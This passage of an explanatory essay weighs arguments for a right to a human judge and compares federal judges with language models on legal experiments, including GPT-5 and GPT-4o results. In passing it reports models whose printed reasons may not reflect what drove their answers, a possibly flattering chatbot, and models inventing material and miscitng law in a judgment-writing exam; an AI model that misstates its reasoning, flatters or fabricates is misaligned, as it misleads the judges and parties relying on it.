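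Tasioulas replies that it also matters how a decision comes to match the law. In his view, the rule of law mainly protects rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons and act on the result. An explanation respects the tenant's autonomy only if she can follow it, if it justifies the order, and if that justification helped to produce the order. He mentions an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The presence of snow doesn't justify classifying an animal as a wolf, even if the classifier was right nearly every time.

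Tasioulas also wants someone to answer for the order, so his objection extends to programs that follow rules written by people, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument did not cover. He allows that such a program might supply the right kind of explanation, but argues that it could not commit itself to the law, or stand behind its reading of the law in this tenant's case, because it cannot step back and consider whether to do so. Its designers would be responsible to everyone it affects for the system as a whole, whereas a judge answers to this tenant for this order. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. The offenders' preference suggests that people facing a sentence care about more than accuracy, but it doesn't prove that answerability is worth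 the extra mistakes.

Tasioulas's third value is reciprocity, which means that citizens and officials guide themselves by the same law and reason with each other about it in a trial. He borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws*, in which slave doctors prescribe by trial and error and explain nothing, while free doctors discuss the illness with their patients and treat them only with their consent. Most people would prefer the free doctor. But Plato's free doctor also understands disease better, so we can't infer from the comparison which doctor to choose if the one who explains nothing cured more people.

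The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson wanted a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines learned to imitate moral reasoning. They propose role-reversibility, the principle that whoever judges should also be liable to be judged. The judge in the rent case, unlike a program, could one day be a tenant or a defendant. Whether the argument succeeds depends on why reversibility matters. If it matters because vulnerable judges take more care, a sufficiently careful machine would do as well. If it matters because citizens should be judged only by their equals, no improvement in the machine would help. In practice, though, a judge who owns her home is unlikely to be evicted over unpaid rent, so the equality may be rather formal.

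Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, relies instead on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to people simply as moral agents. She thinks that when a judge imposes a life sentence, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, somebody has to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the decision for this particular person while appreciating what it will do to their life. Reading out a system's conclusion is not enough, even if every expert would agree with it. She limits the claim to high-stakes decisions, and mainly to relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. She treats autonomous weapons, where the argument from dignity is better known, as a separate problem.

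Susienka's account is less convincing when she says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". Doctors use survival rates to advise individual patients every day, and a judge who doubts that a tenant will keep up instalments is probably generalising from earlier tenants. It is also unclear how often human judges meet her standard. A judge with forty rent claims to hear in a morning may bear very little moral weight for any of them. Susienka would count that as a failure too, but it means that a right to recognition would require more than a human judge.

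In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl base the objection on the duties of consideration that decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. These duties are partly epistemic, about what the decision-maker has to find out and understand, and partly practical, about how she acts on it. They argue that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. For example, a judge who signs an order for 2,200 without knowing whether the model took account of the boiler has arguably not considered the tenant's defence, even if 2,200 is the right amount. But the duties fall on the person who uses the system. If a more transparent system would let her fulfil them, the argument supports better software at least as much as it supports a human decision.

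### The reply that people want better decisions

Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, turned that last point into a general strategy in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). In 2024, Cary Coglianese, of the University of Pennsylvania, described the result as a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of the right to a human decision, but Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, quotes him as attributing the limits on machines to "technical constraints" rather than moral first principles.

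As Cox presents it, Huq's argument starts from the many judgements people make before a system handles its first case, when they select the data, the objective and the acceptable kinds of error. A demand for human judgement must therefore concern a particular moment, after the system has been applied to the person concerned. Huq examines the reasons for insisting on that moment and finds that they call for a decision with certain qualities. If a system is biased, its developers should correct it, since replacing it with biased officials would not help. Officials can treat people as numbers too, and a quick answer may respect an applicant more than a long wait for a human one.

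The case of Catherine Taylor illustrates the disagreement. An automated background check wrongly flagged her file, and she could not get US housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person checked. Many critics of automation think this shows why people must remain involved. Huq distinguishes the short-term gain of catching one mistake from the longer-term gain of improving the system, so that the next applicant would not depend on someone's conscientiousness.

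A machine can also be the better choice even if it does worse in some cases. Cox gives an example from driving. Experienced drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels, because swerving puts the car in a ditch. Kangaroos call for a different response, which a human driver might work out on the spot and a machine might not. But if squirrels are common and kangaroos are rare, a machine that reliably handles squirrels could still save more lives.

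This reply works well against grounds that describe a quality of the decision, such as freedom from bias, a sound explanation or proper attention to the evidence. It works less well against answerability and recognition, which concern who decides. Huq's supporters could say that a decision is better when an answerable person makes it. But if only people can be answerable in the relevant way, the right to a better decision would include a right to a human one.

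Huq also made an exception for matters with "normative shades", which include much of what courts decide. Cox notes that this exception rested partly on what machines could not do in 2020. Language models now write plausible moral arguments and judicial opinions, so the exception needs another basis. She bases it on normative uncertainty, but that uncertainty also weakens the argument from explanation.

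### The judge who tosses a coin

Cox says that people who demand explanations want the reasons that justify a decision to be the reasons that produced it. She calls this an aligned explanation. People may be unable to get one from a machine because its workings are too complex to understand, or because they can see which correlations it used but not why those correlations should matter. Software that explains another model usually does so with a simpler approximation of it, but the approximation did not produce the decision.

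Cox's objection concerns a judge who has good reasons and knows what they are, so it does not depend on the usual reply that human minds are opaque too.

She imagines a case called *Primo v. Turner*. Turner, a security researcher, sees an empty self-driving car heading out of control towards a crowded junction. She can hack into it, but can only make it swerve right, where a cyclist named Primo is riding. She does so, the car hits Primo, and he sues her. Turner pleads public necessity, the defence that she caused the harm to prevent a public disaster.

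The judge gives each of two theories about what he ought to do a 50% chance of being correct. Under the first, necessity does not excuse a defendant from paying damages when she used someone as a mere means of saving others, so Primo should win. Under the second, necessity is a complete defence, so Turner should win. Under each theory, the opposite ruling is obviously and seriously wrong.

Cox argues that the judge may rationally toss a coin but should not say so in his opinion. A ruling for Turner that mentioned the coin would differ from one that gave only the legal argument. Both theories would condemn the ruling that mentioned it, because they agree that the case is not a toss-up, even though they disagree about who should win. A rational judge who wants to do the right thing therefore publishes only the legal argument for whichever side wins the toss. The loser receives a respectable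 justification and never learns that a coin decided the case.

Exact ties are rare, but Cox says that the same thing happens when a judge leans one way and resolves the remaining doubt by a more sophisticated method than tossing a coin. She accepts that judges sometimes admit their doubts, and that doing so has drawbacks. She also doesn't think that easy cases support the argument from explanation, because when every plausible theory favours the same party, the opinion doesn't reveal which theory the judge would follow in a harder case.

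Her argument defeats a demand for complete alignment, since neither the machine nor the ideal judge can meet it. It is less effective against Ebrahimi Afrouzi's more modest demand. The judge used the coin only to choose between two rulings that each had a serious legal argument behind it, and would not have tossed it if there had been no argument for Turner. Legal reasons therefore influenced the outcome without settling it, but they played no part in the syntax monster's rulings.

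### When following the likelier theory is a mistake

Anyone who promises a better decision has to know what "better" means, and normative uncertainty also makes that difficult. Cox thinks developers and their defenders usually respond by picking the most plausible theory and building the machine to follow it. A numerical example shows how this can go wrong.

Suppose a judge has to choose between ordering the tenant to pay everything at once (X) and ordering instalments (Y). She gives 60% credence to a theory that prizes punctual performance of contracts, on which X is slightly better than Y. She gives 40% to a theory that prizes keeping people housed, on which X would be a grave wrong because it would probably cost the tenant her home. Scored relative to Y, the options look like this:

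| Order | Likelier theory (60%) | Rival theory (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: pay at once | +1 | −10 | −3.4 |
| Y: instalments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of X is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10), or −3.4, so a judge who takes both theories into account orders instalments. A system built on the likelier theory alone compares +1 with 0 and orders immediate payment. X would be the better choice only if the judge's credence in the first theory exceeded 10/11, or about 91%.

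Cox's own version has the same structure but no scores. She gives one theory a credence of 90% and the other 10%. Ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake if the first theory is right, and ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake if the second is right. A machine that follows only the first theory rules for the defendant to avoid the minor mistake, despite a 10% chance of making the huge one.

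She has a good reason to leave out the scores. An expected value makes sense only if both theories measure wrongness on the same scale, and she points out that this is often disputed. If the rival theory's −10 is equivalent to only −1 on the first theory's scale, the expected value of X becomes 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2, and the judge should order payment at once after all. The theories themselves may not determine which conversion is correct, and some theories only rank options and don't measure how much worse one is than another. The table hides this problem by putting both sets of scores in the same units.

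Another of Cox's cases avoids the difficulty. One theory has a credence of 51% and the other 49%. A ruling for the plaintiff is right under both theories, while a ruling for the defendant is acceptable only under the likelier one. A machine that uses only the likelier theory might rule for the defendant, with a 49% chance of error and no benefit. Recognising that this is irrational doesn't require a common scale. Such cases are probably less common than those in which each theory favours a different party.

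The rent example also simplifies by treating X and Y as orders without reasons. For Cox, a ruling consists of an order and an opinion, so the same order with different reasons is a different option. If the judge orders instalments, she will presumably defend them with arguments from the rival theory, which she thinks is probably false, and not mention the calculation, which is the same problem the coin raised. Real judges, as Cox acknowledges, don't have complete theories and exact credences, and they may have other options, such as sending the parties to mediation.

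This doesn't show that only a human can decide well. A programmer could enter both theories, with their credences and scores, and the machine would compute −3.4 and order instalments. Cox replies that no method for resolving normative uncertainty is generally accepted, so building in this one would again be "just picking". But human judges lack an accepted method too, and a judge who follows one doctrine whatever the stakes makes the same mistake as the machine. The example therefore counts against fixing an objective in advance, which people can also do.

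### How much to settle in advance

Cox largely accepts this. She thinks the debate should shift from humans and machines to what she calls the scope of choice, which is how much to decide at once. A court could settle each issue as it arises, decide whole cases one by one, or adopt a single theory for every future case. Installing a conventional machine amounts to choosing the third.

The scope can change the result even when nobody's views change. Cox adapts an example about panels of judges, from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, to a single judge who is unsure which approach to follow. In the rent case, suppose the tenant can have a reduction only if the disrepair provision covers boilers and she gave proper notice. The judge considers three approaches equally plausible:

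| Approach | Does the provision cover boilers? | Was the notice proper? | Reduce the rent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

If the judge settles each issue separately, two of the three approaches favour the tenant on each, and she gets her reduction. If the judge looks at the case as a whole, two of the three favour the landlord, and the tenant gets nothing. Someone who programs a machine to use one method or the other is deciding the outcome of some cases, perhaps without realising it.

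Cox offers considerations for choosing a scope but no formula. Drivers have no time to deliberate in an emergency and do best to avoid dilemmas, so it makes sense to settle their rules in advance. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, and a new case may reveal a consideration that changes how plausible the competing theories seem. This favours a narrower scope for courts and gives Huq's exception a basis that does not depend on machines being bad at moral argument.

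A narrower scope need not exclude machines. Cox points to research on assistance games, in which a machine tries to achieve a person's objective without being certain what that objective is, so it acts cautiously and asks questions. Such a machine works case by case, as she thinks a judge should, but only in conversation with people. Asking will not be enough if the person is also unsure what the objective should be. She suggests that judges could use language models to find conflicts among their own principles, although she worries that a flattering chatbot would make them overconfident.

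### If machines became more accurate than people

We can call a machine more accurate only if we have an independent way to tell which decisions were right. In the rent case, we can check the bank transfers and, in time, whether the tenant keeps up her instalments. For the size of a "reasonable" reduction, there may be only other judges' opinions to compare against, and agreeing with them more often wouldn't show that the machine was right more often. Cox's objection to fixed objectives would therefore still stand even after a machine had long succeeded on factual questions. The objection would be weaker against a machine that kept several theories open and referred the difficult choices to a person.

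Where accuracy has a clear meaning, the grounds for a right to a human decision that concern the decision's quality would no longer hold, provided that the machine was also transparent enough to meet the duty of consideration. Any decision-maker, human or machine, would still have to explain its decisions, and tests might show that the machine met this demand more fully than Cox's judge does. Only the version of role-reversibility that concerns equality among citizens would still support a right to a human decision.

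The arguments from answerability and recognition would still hold, because they never depended on the machine being wrong. But they may not require a person to work out the answer. A judge could study the machine's proposal, endorse it for this tenant and defend it to her in person. Susienka doubts that this would be enough in practice, because she expects psychological and institutional pressure to discourage judges from overriding the machine. She cites Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that people in this position may serve mainly to absorb the blame. If judges cannot realistically reject the machine's proposal, they take little responsibility by endorsing it.

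Tasioulas says explicitly that the value of answerability might be outweighed, but he doesn't say what that would take. If human judges got 10 rent orders in every 100 wrong and the machine got 4 wrong, giving everyone a human judge would mean 6 more wrong orders per 100. One solution would be to let each tenant choose, since people can usually waive their rights. The offenders who spoke to Dhami could then have their human judge at their own risk. But Susienka also thinks that citizens who stop making such decisions lose the habit of taking responsibility for their laws, and Tasioulas worries that they would lose the skill to check the machines. A tenant can't waive either concern, because the loss would also fall on everyone else.

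## The same case put to federal judges and to language models

Comparing a judge's error rate with a machine's requires giving both the same case. In each of two studies, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran took an experiment that other researchers had run on US federal judges and repeated it with a language model. Press reports of the second study said GPT-5 was legally correct 100% of the time and the judges 52%. How strongly this supports automating some legal decisions depends on what counted as correct in the study.

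### A war crimes appeal

In the first experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 federal judges to decide a simulated appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the case combined a precedent that either supported or went against the lower court's decision with a defendant who was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw only one version, so about eight judges decided each.

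The precedent had no detectable effect on the federal judges, but the rates at which they affirmed the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. If that means percentage points, the difference is about seven judges in each group of fifteen or sixteen. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, found the opposite of the judges' pattern among 91 students from elite US law schools. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that it behaved like the students.

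| Who decided | Effect of the precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detectable | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None to speak of |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None to speak of |

Posner and Saran wrote in the first version of their paper that the model followed the law "more accurately than the judges did", but this is not obvious. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent they used as weak. A court can have good legal reasons for giving a weak precedent little weight, so a model that responds strongly to it may be giving it too much weight.

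Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reported little success with such prompts, and the October revision reported none.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran's summary of the study, suggests that this formalism, the tendency to decide strictly by the legal rules, is embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts on one model are weak evidence for that claim. The language model Claude wrote the summary, and Posner and Saran edited it lightly. Where Claude suggested that AI could be valuable in cases that require applying rules strictly, they added that they doubted there were many such cases.

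Posner gave a more plausible explanation in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. In the war crimes experiment, for example, the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy questions but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. A model trained on those opinions would learn that judges decide by precedent.

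The judges' reasons also have the same defect as the language models' answers in the hint experiments, because sympathy changed the judges' decisions and their explanations left it out. The experiment establishes this only for the group, since nobody can tell which judges would have decided differently with the other defendant. On this evidence, Posner's first objection to AI judges, that the reasons they print may not be the ones that led to their decisions, also applies to federal judges.

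### A car accident in the wrong state

In the second experiment, a passenger is injured in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The accident happened in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, or the other way round, and the case is before a court in Wyoming or South Dakota. The court must first decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies, which affects how much the passenger can recover because one of those two states caps damages. Wyoming has a rule, *lex loci delicti*, that selects the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in this case is the state where both people live.

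Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave this case to 61 federal judges, who had realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide. They varied the court, the place of the accident, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions with seven or eight judges each. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

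Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with language models in *Silicon Formalism*. Like Klerman and Spamann, they defined an error as a departure from the law that the judge was supposed to apply. A Wyoming judge was therefore correct to choose the law of the accident state, and a South Dakota judge was correct to choose the law of the home state. The quality of the judge's reasons and the fairness of the result did not affect the score. GPT-5 was right every time, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports, and so was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some other models made errors.

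The judges' score of 52% could come from guessing, but judges who decided in several other ways would also score about that. The table gives the expected scores of four imaginary judges, assuming that all eight versions are equally common.

| How the judge chooses | Wyoming (rule) | South Dakota (standard) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the court's own doctrine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the accident state | 100% | 0% | 50% |
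| Always picks the state without a cap | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any judge who ignores which court she is sitting in will be right about half the time. An overall score of 52% therefore means much the same as Klerman and Spamann's own conclusion that the law made little difference, but it doesn't show what did. Their summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, which Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog, gives some indication. Judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to apply the older rule instead, and judges favoured plaintiffs somewhat under both. The real judges seem to have been a mixture of the second and third imaginary ones.

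The overall score of 52% also combines two quite different figures. According to a database abstract of the article, Klerman and Spamann found that judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and less than 50% of the time in South Dakota. Nearly one judge in four therefore departed from Wyoming's clear rule. If the two groups were about equal in size, an overall score of 52% would mean that the South Dakota judges were right only about 27% of the time. With some thirty judges in each group, a gap of 50 points would ordinarily be statistically significant, but *Silicon Formalism* says that the difference between the rule and the standard was not. The 77% and the 52% probably come from different ways of counting, so it would be unwise to rely much on either exact figure.

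A South Dakota judge who picked the accident state may also not have made an error. *Silicon Formalism* allows that she "may be exercising the discretion the standard affords". If so, GPT-5's perfect score under the standard shows that it always gave the answer the experimenters preferred, even though a court may be free to give another. Its perfect score under the Wyoming rule is easier to interpret. The model also switched states when the court changed. A fixed preference for the accident state would not have produced that switch, so the model was responding to the content of the doctrine.

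There are two further reasons for caution. The original study has been public since 2021, so GPT-5 may have seen the case and its answers during training. Rewriting the file with other states and other facts would be an easy way to check. Also, running one model repeatedly is more like asking one judge many times than asking many judges. The consistency of those runs shows what would happen if every court used GPT-5. The model would treat similar passengers alike, and if it misapplied a doctrine, it would decide all their cases wrongly.

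### Mistakes, or good judgement

In a passage from *Judge AI* quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy consequences. They don't conclude from the results that the machine is the better judge. The other reading of the results is that the human judges got the case wrong.

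There is evidence for each reading. *Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out that judges take an oath to put aside their feelings towards litigants. A defendant who lost his appeal because he was unsympathetic would have a serious grievance. Posner said in his lecture that some of the judges in the accident case made factual or legal errors, which can't be counted as wisdom. But the 2021 version of the accident study by Klerman and Spamann reports that many judges opted for full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap, which looks more deliberate. A judge who thinks it unjust to leave an injured passenger short of money might well choose the state whose law avoids this.

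However, it is too early to accept the more flattering reading, that experienced judges know when to let sympathy override a rule. Sympathy had a large effect on the 31 judges in the war crimes case and no detectable effect on the 61 in the accident case, although the second experiment was larger and preregistered. The two cases differ in many ways, so both results may be right, but we don't yet know in which kinds of case sympathy affects judges.

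Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, who are worse judges than professionals. This doesn't follow. Students may be worse at many parts of the job, such as running a trial or assessing a witness, and still be better at ignoring legally irrelevant facts. The experiment tested only two influences on one decision. To conclude that GPT-4o did worse on this task, we would first have to know that the judges' responses were better, which is the point in dispute.

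A follow-up experiment could separate mistakes from deliberate departures. After the judges had decided, the researchers could show them what Wyoming's rule required and ask whether they wanted to change their answer. A judge who had misread the rule would presumably change it, while one who thought the cap unjust would not. Giving judges more time or a law clerk's help should also reduce mistakes without affecting deliberate departures. The researchers could also break down the existing results by whether the correct answer triggered the cap. Judges who applied the old rule out of habit would be wrong in South Dakota with or without a cap. Judges who wanted to compensate the passenger would be wrong in both states, but only when there was a cap.

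Written reasons would be of limited help. A judge who says that the cap is unjust is evidently not confused, but one who doesn't say so may be confused or may be hiding her real grounds, as Cox's coin-tossing judge does.

None of these tests would show that a deliberate departure was justified. For that we need a view about when a judge may disregard the law she has sworn to apply, and Posner and Saran are right that this depends on "jurisprudential questions that have stumped scholars for centuries". A committed textualist would count every departure as a failure, however carefully the judge had considered it. Someone who thinks judges should soften harsh rules would want to know which departures did so, and whether another judge would have done the same for the same passenger, because even a good departure has a drawback if relief from the cap depends on which judge hears the case.

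### Where the law leaves more room

In both experiments, the models could reach an answer by following a legal doctrine. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test that left more to their judgement. The researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party would be fully compensated. Economists who study law call this efficient breach, and some approve of it, while others think people should keep their promises. The test covered 158,388 pieces of advice. In the basic version, where the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time.

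The models were giving advice, and a model might decide differently as a judge. Even so, the gap between them makes it hard to talk about "Judge AI" as having a single legal philosophy. Whoever buys a model for a court could therefore be making a decision about contract law, perhaps without the court having asked. One court could get a model whose answers strongly favour efficient breach, and another could get a model whose answers strongly oppose it.

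The meaning of ordinary words raises a similar problem. In his lecture, Posner mentions a federal appellate judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the outcome of the case did not depend on it. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that language models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and matched people's poorly. This is a particular problem for a judge who consults a model to learn how people use a word.

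The parties' arguments are another source of variation, which neither of Posner and Saran's experiments examined. A judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be little point in a hearing, but the outcome shouldn't depend on who could afford the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far a model's decision changed with the quality of the advocate. They took 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had disagreed on all of them, so there was no agreed answer to score the models against. Suttle and Lillis had stronger and weaker models write arguments for each side, then gave different combinations of these to a range of models acting as judge.

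Suttle and Lillis chose the three countries because models seem to know more US law than English or Irish law. A model might be harder to persuade where it knows the law well. If it were easier to persuade on US cases, that would suggest it was responding to the legal substance of the arguments, which it could recognise better there. Earlier research they cite found that larger models and models trained to reason are harder to persuade, and that models give way more easily on subjective questions than on factual ones. If the second finding carries over to law, a model judge would be most easily swayed by a skilled advocate where a standard or discretion leaves it most freedom, as with the size of our tenant's reduction, though human judges also have most reason to listen to advocates there.

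Posner would leave close cases to people. He said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". But people can argue about such a choice only if they know the judge made one, and the judges in the war crimes experiment left the deciding factor out of their opinions.

### Writing a judgment, and marking it

Courts do more than apply a doctrine to agreed facts. In 2025, Poland's Public Procurement Office wanted to know how far language models could help its National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, on the Chamber's entrance examination under the same conditions as human candidates. The first part has 50 multiple-choice questions on the law, and the second gives candidates two hours to write a judgment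 on a case study.

All three models did satisfactorily in the first part and none passed the second. They made up material, cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly. The researchers had built their system using five earlier examinations, on which its results had looked reasonably good, so those results were a poor guide to how the examiners would mark the actual examination. These models are now well behind the best available, and a repeat with newer ones might go differently. The result still shows that accuracy on questions with a set answer, which *Silicon Formalism* also measured, doesn't establish that a model can write a sound judgment.

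Karp and colleagues also had language models mark the papers, and the models' marks often diverged from those of the official committee. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) investigated this problem with newer models, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three people and three models rated pieces of legal reasoning. The models agreed with one another about how comprehensive the reasoning was much more than the people did, by 0.41 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Yet each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus, with correlations ranging from 0.16 to 0.33 (for GPT-5.5).

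The paper concludes that the models followed a pattern they shared rather than human judgement. That may be so, but the people agreed so little that there was hardly a common human judgement to follow. Even an excellent grader would correlate weakly with the average of three people who barely agree. This is a problem for Volokh's blind competition, which relies on a panel of experts. If they disagreed this much, a program could pass or fail depending on which experts were on the panel. The models' greater agreement with one another would not be a good reason to replace the panel with them.

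### What a case file leaves out

In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the researchers had already settled the facts, picked out the legal issue and limited the possible outcomes, so they delegated only the application of law to the models. The hard part of the rent case may come earlier, in settling the facts. The tenant says she telephoned about the boiler in November, the landlord says she never did, and there is no record of the call. Someone has to listen to both of them, notice that the landlord's account has changed since his first letter, and ask him about it. If a written vignette says that a witness seemed evasive, its writer has already made a judgement that the judge would otherwise have to make herself.

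Real judges also work under pressures that were missing from the experiments. In the experiments, no passenger would lose money if a judge chose the wrong state, and no appeal court would correct her. Klerman and Spamann measured how strongly the law constrains judges when there is no appeal or public scrutiny. The same judges might have followed the rule more closely in open court, so 77% is an uncertain guide to how often courts apply a clear rule correctly. A fair comparison would set the model against a judge who has a clerk, opposing lawyers and a court above her.

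New law is even harder to test, because an experiment that scores answers as correct needs a correct answer in advance. Suttle and Lillis come closer to testing it by using appeals that divided the judges. But the model that wrote the summaries worked from the full opinions, including the dissents, and reduced the facts to three paragraphs. By then the judges had already worked out which facts mattered and what the competing arguments were, whereas the first court asked whether a disrepair provision covers boilers has to work that out for itself.

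## Courts in England and Wales, and arbitration by consent

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls (the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales), expects software to decide many routine cases, though he is describing what Parliament and the public might one day allow. Sir Colin Birss, due to succeed him in November 2026, has issued a policy for the tools judges use now, which bars software from deciding any cases. They come closest to disagreeing over human review, which Birss makes compulsory and Vos thinks may use up much of the time the software saves.

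### Two minutes or two years

In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) softened his earlier claim that people would never let machines make emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives. He recalled a school debate in which the prevailing view was that nobody would put up with speed cameras. He now accepted that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about child custody or the end of a life.

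His usual, less dramatic example is the assessment of damages for personal injury. When someone proves that a defendant negligently injured her, the court sets the amount largely by looking at what earlier courts awarded for similar injuries. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, said that nobody could really tell him why AI should not do this in a couple of minutes, when the wait for a judge might be two years. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, cited in support a recommendation by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, to consider algorithmic systems for compensation claims. He called the assessment "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once a machine has every relevant recent case.

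Valuing an injury claim is partly a matter of looking up comparable awards. But first someone has to find out how bad the injury is, whether the back pain will last and whether the claimant could return to work. The parties often disagree about these facts, and past awards won't settle them.

Past awards also can't show whether the general level of awards is right. In *Heil v Rankin* (2000), the Court of Appeal decided that damages for serious injuries had fallen too low, and raised the highest awards by about a third. A machine trained on awards from the 1990s would have kept reproducing the old level while scoring very well for accuracy. Vos warned that an AI decision reflects the state of intelligence at one point in time and does not draw on human thought as it develops, and that later generations may be unable to check it.

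So the example supports a division of labour in which a machine could apply the going rate to an agreed injury, while judges settled disputed facts and periodically reconsidered the rate. This would suit the gradual view well, but a defender of the reserved core could accept it too.

### What Vos would keep for human judges

Vos thinks judicial decisions differ from other official decisions because they come last. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, and if it gets the sum wrong, she can go to court. If the court gets it wrong and she has used up her appeals, she has nowhere else to go, since Parliament is unlikely to change the law over a single error, such as a machine undervaluing one person's broken wrist.

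This argument supports having a human at the end of the process, but it doesn't obviously require one at the beginning. Vos acknowledged that many people would ask why machines should not take the routine decisions if the loser could appeal to a human judge.

However, the protection an appeal gives depends on its scope. As Vos also pointed out, an appeal court does not allow an appeal simply because it would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. Suppose a machine rejects the tenant's claim that she telephoned about her boiler in November. On an ordinary appeal, the human judge would mostly ask whether the evidence could support that finding, and perhaps no person would ever decide whether she made the call. To be the human last resort Vos wants, the appeal would have to be a fresh hearing. If many losing parties asked for one, human judges would again have to decide many of the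 cases.

In his Edinburgh speech of April 2026, Vos gave five reasons why humans will remain important to justice:

1. Human judges will have to make the final appellate decisions about people's basic legal rights.
2. Humans will have to develop legal principles as culture and society adapt to the machines.
3. Machines decide quickly, but people need time to understand and accept the results, and other people will have to help them.
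4. Justice depends on people's confidence in the system as much as on precise outcomes.
5. Modern life is confusing even to the young, so people will still need lawyers to explain it.

Only the first two reserve any decisions for judges. The third and fifth assume that machines already make the decisions and give humans the job of explaining them, which a solicitor or an adviser could do. This is a much smaller role than Sumption or Tasioulas would want for humans. It may also be uncomfortable, because a person who explains a decision she did not make and cannot change is close to the blame-absorbing official Yeung warned about.

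The point about confidence could support either side. Vos (2026), in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, recalled the irritable judges of earlier days, whose erratic decisions were probably appealed no more often than those of steadier colleagues. He used this to show that people sometimes accept less just outcomes as easily as just ones. If so, confidence is a poor guide to a court's quality, and a future public could be just as mistaken in its confidence in machine judges.

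Vos (2026) allowed an exception in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, where he said that having other humans determine final outcomes must be a fundamental right, "at least unless they have accepted some other method of determination in advance". This makes him hard to place on either side of the main dispute. As in the reserved-core view, he leaves final decisions to humans however reliable machines become, but he treats this as a right that people can give up. If human judges were needed because a machine's output cannot be a decision at all, the parties' agreement could not remove that need.

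### The cost of checking

Vos objects to letting the machine advise and the judge decide, which he calls a "half-way house", because people would have to spend time and money checking the advice. He had earlier asked whether judges should be allowed simply to endorse the machine's recommendation, and whether checking it will be possible as machines become cleverer.

The time a judge saves by using a machine's draft depends on how much checking the draft needs. To take invented figures, suppose a judge needs 60 minutes to decide a rent claim without help, and a machine drafts an order in two minutes.

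| How the judge checks the draft | Her time per case | Cases in a 30-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| No draft: she decides from scratch | 60 minutes | 30 |
| Reads the whole file and tests the reasoning | 40 minutes | 45 |
| Reads the draft and looks up one or two points | 10 minutes | 180 |
| Glances at it and approves | 1 minute | 1,800 |

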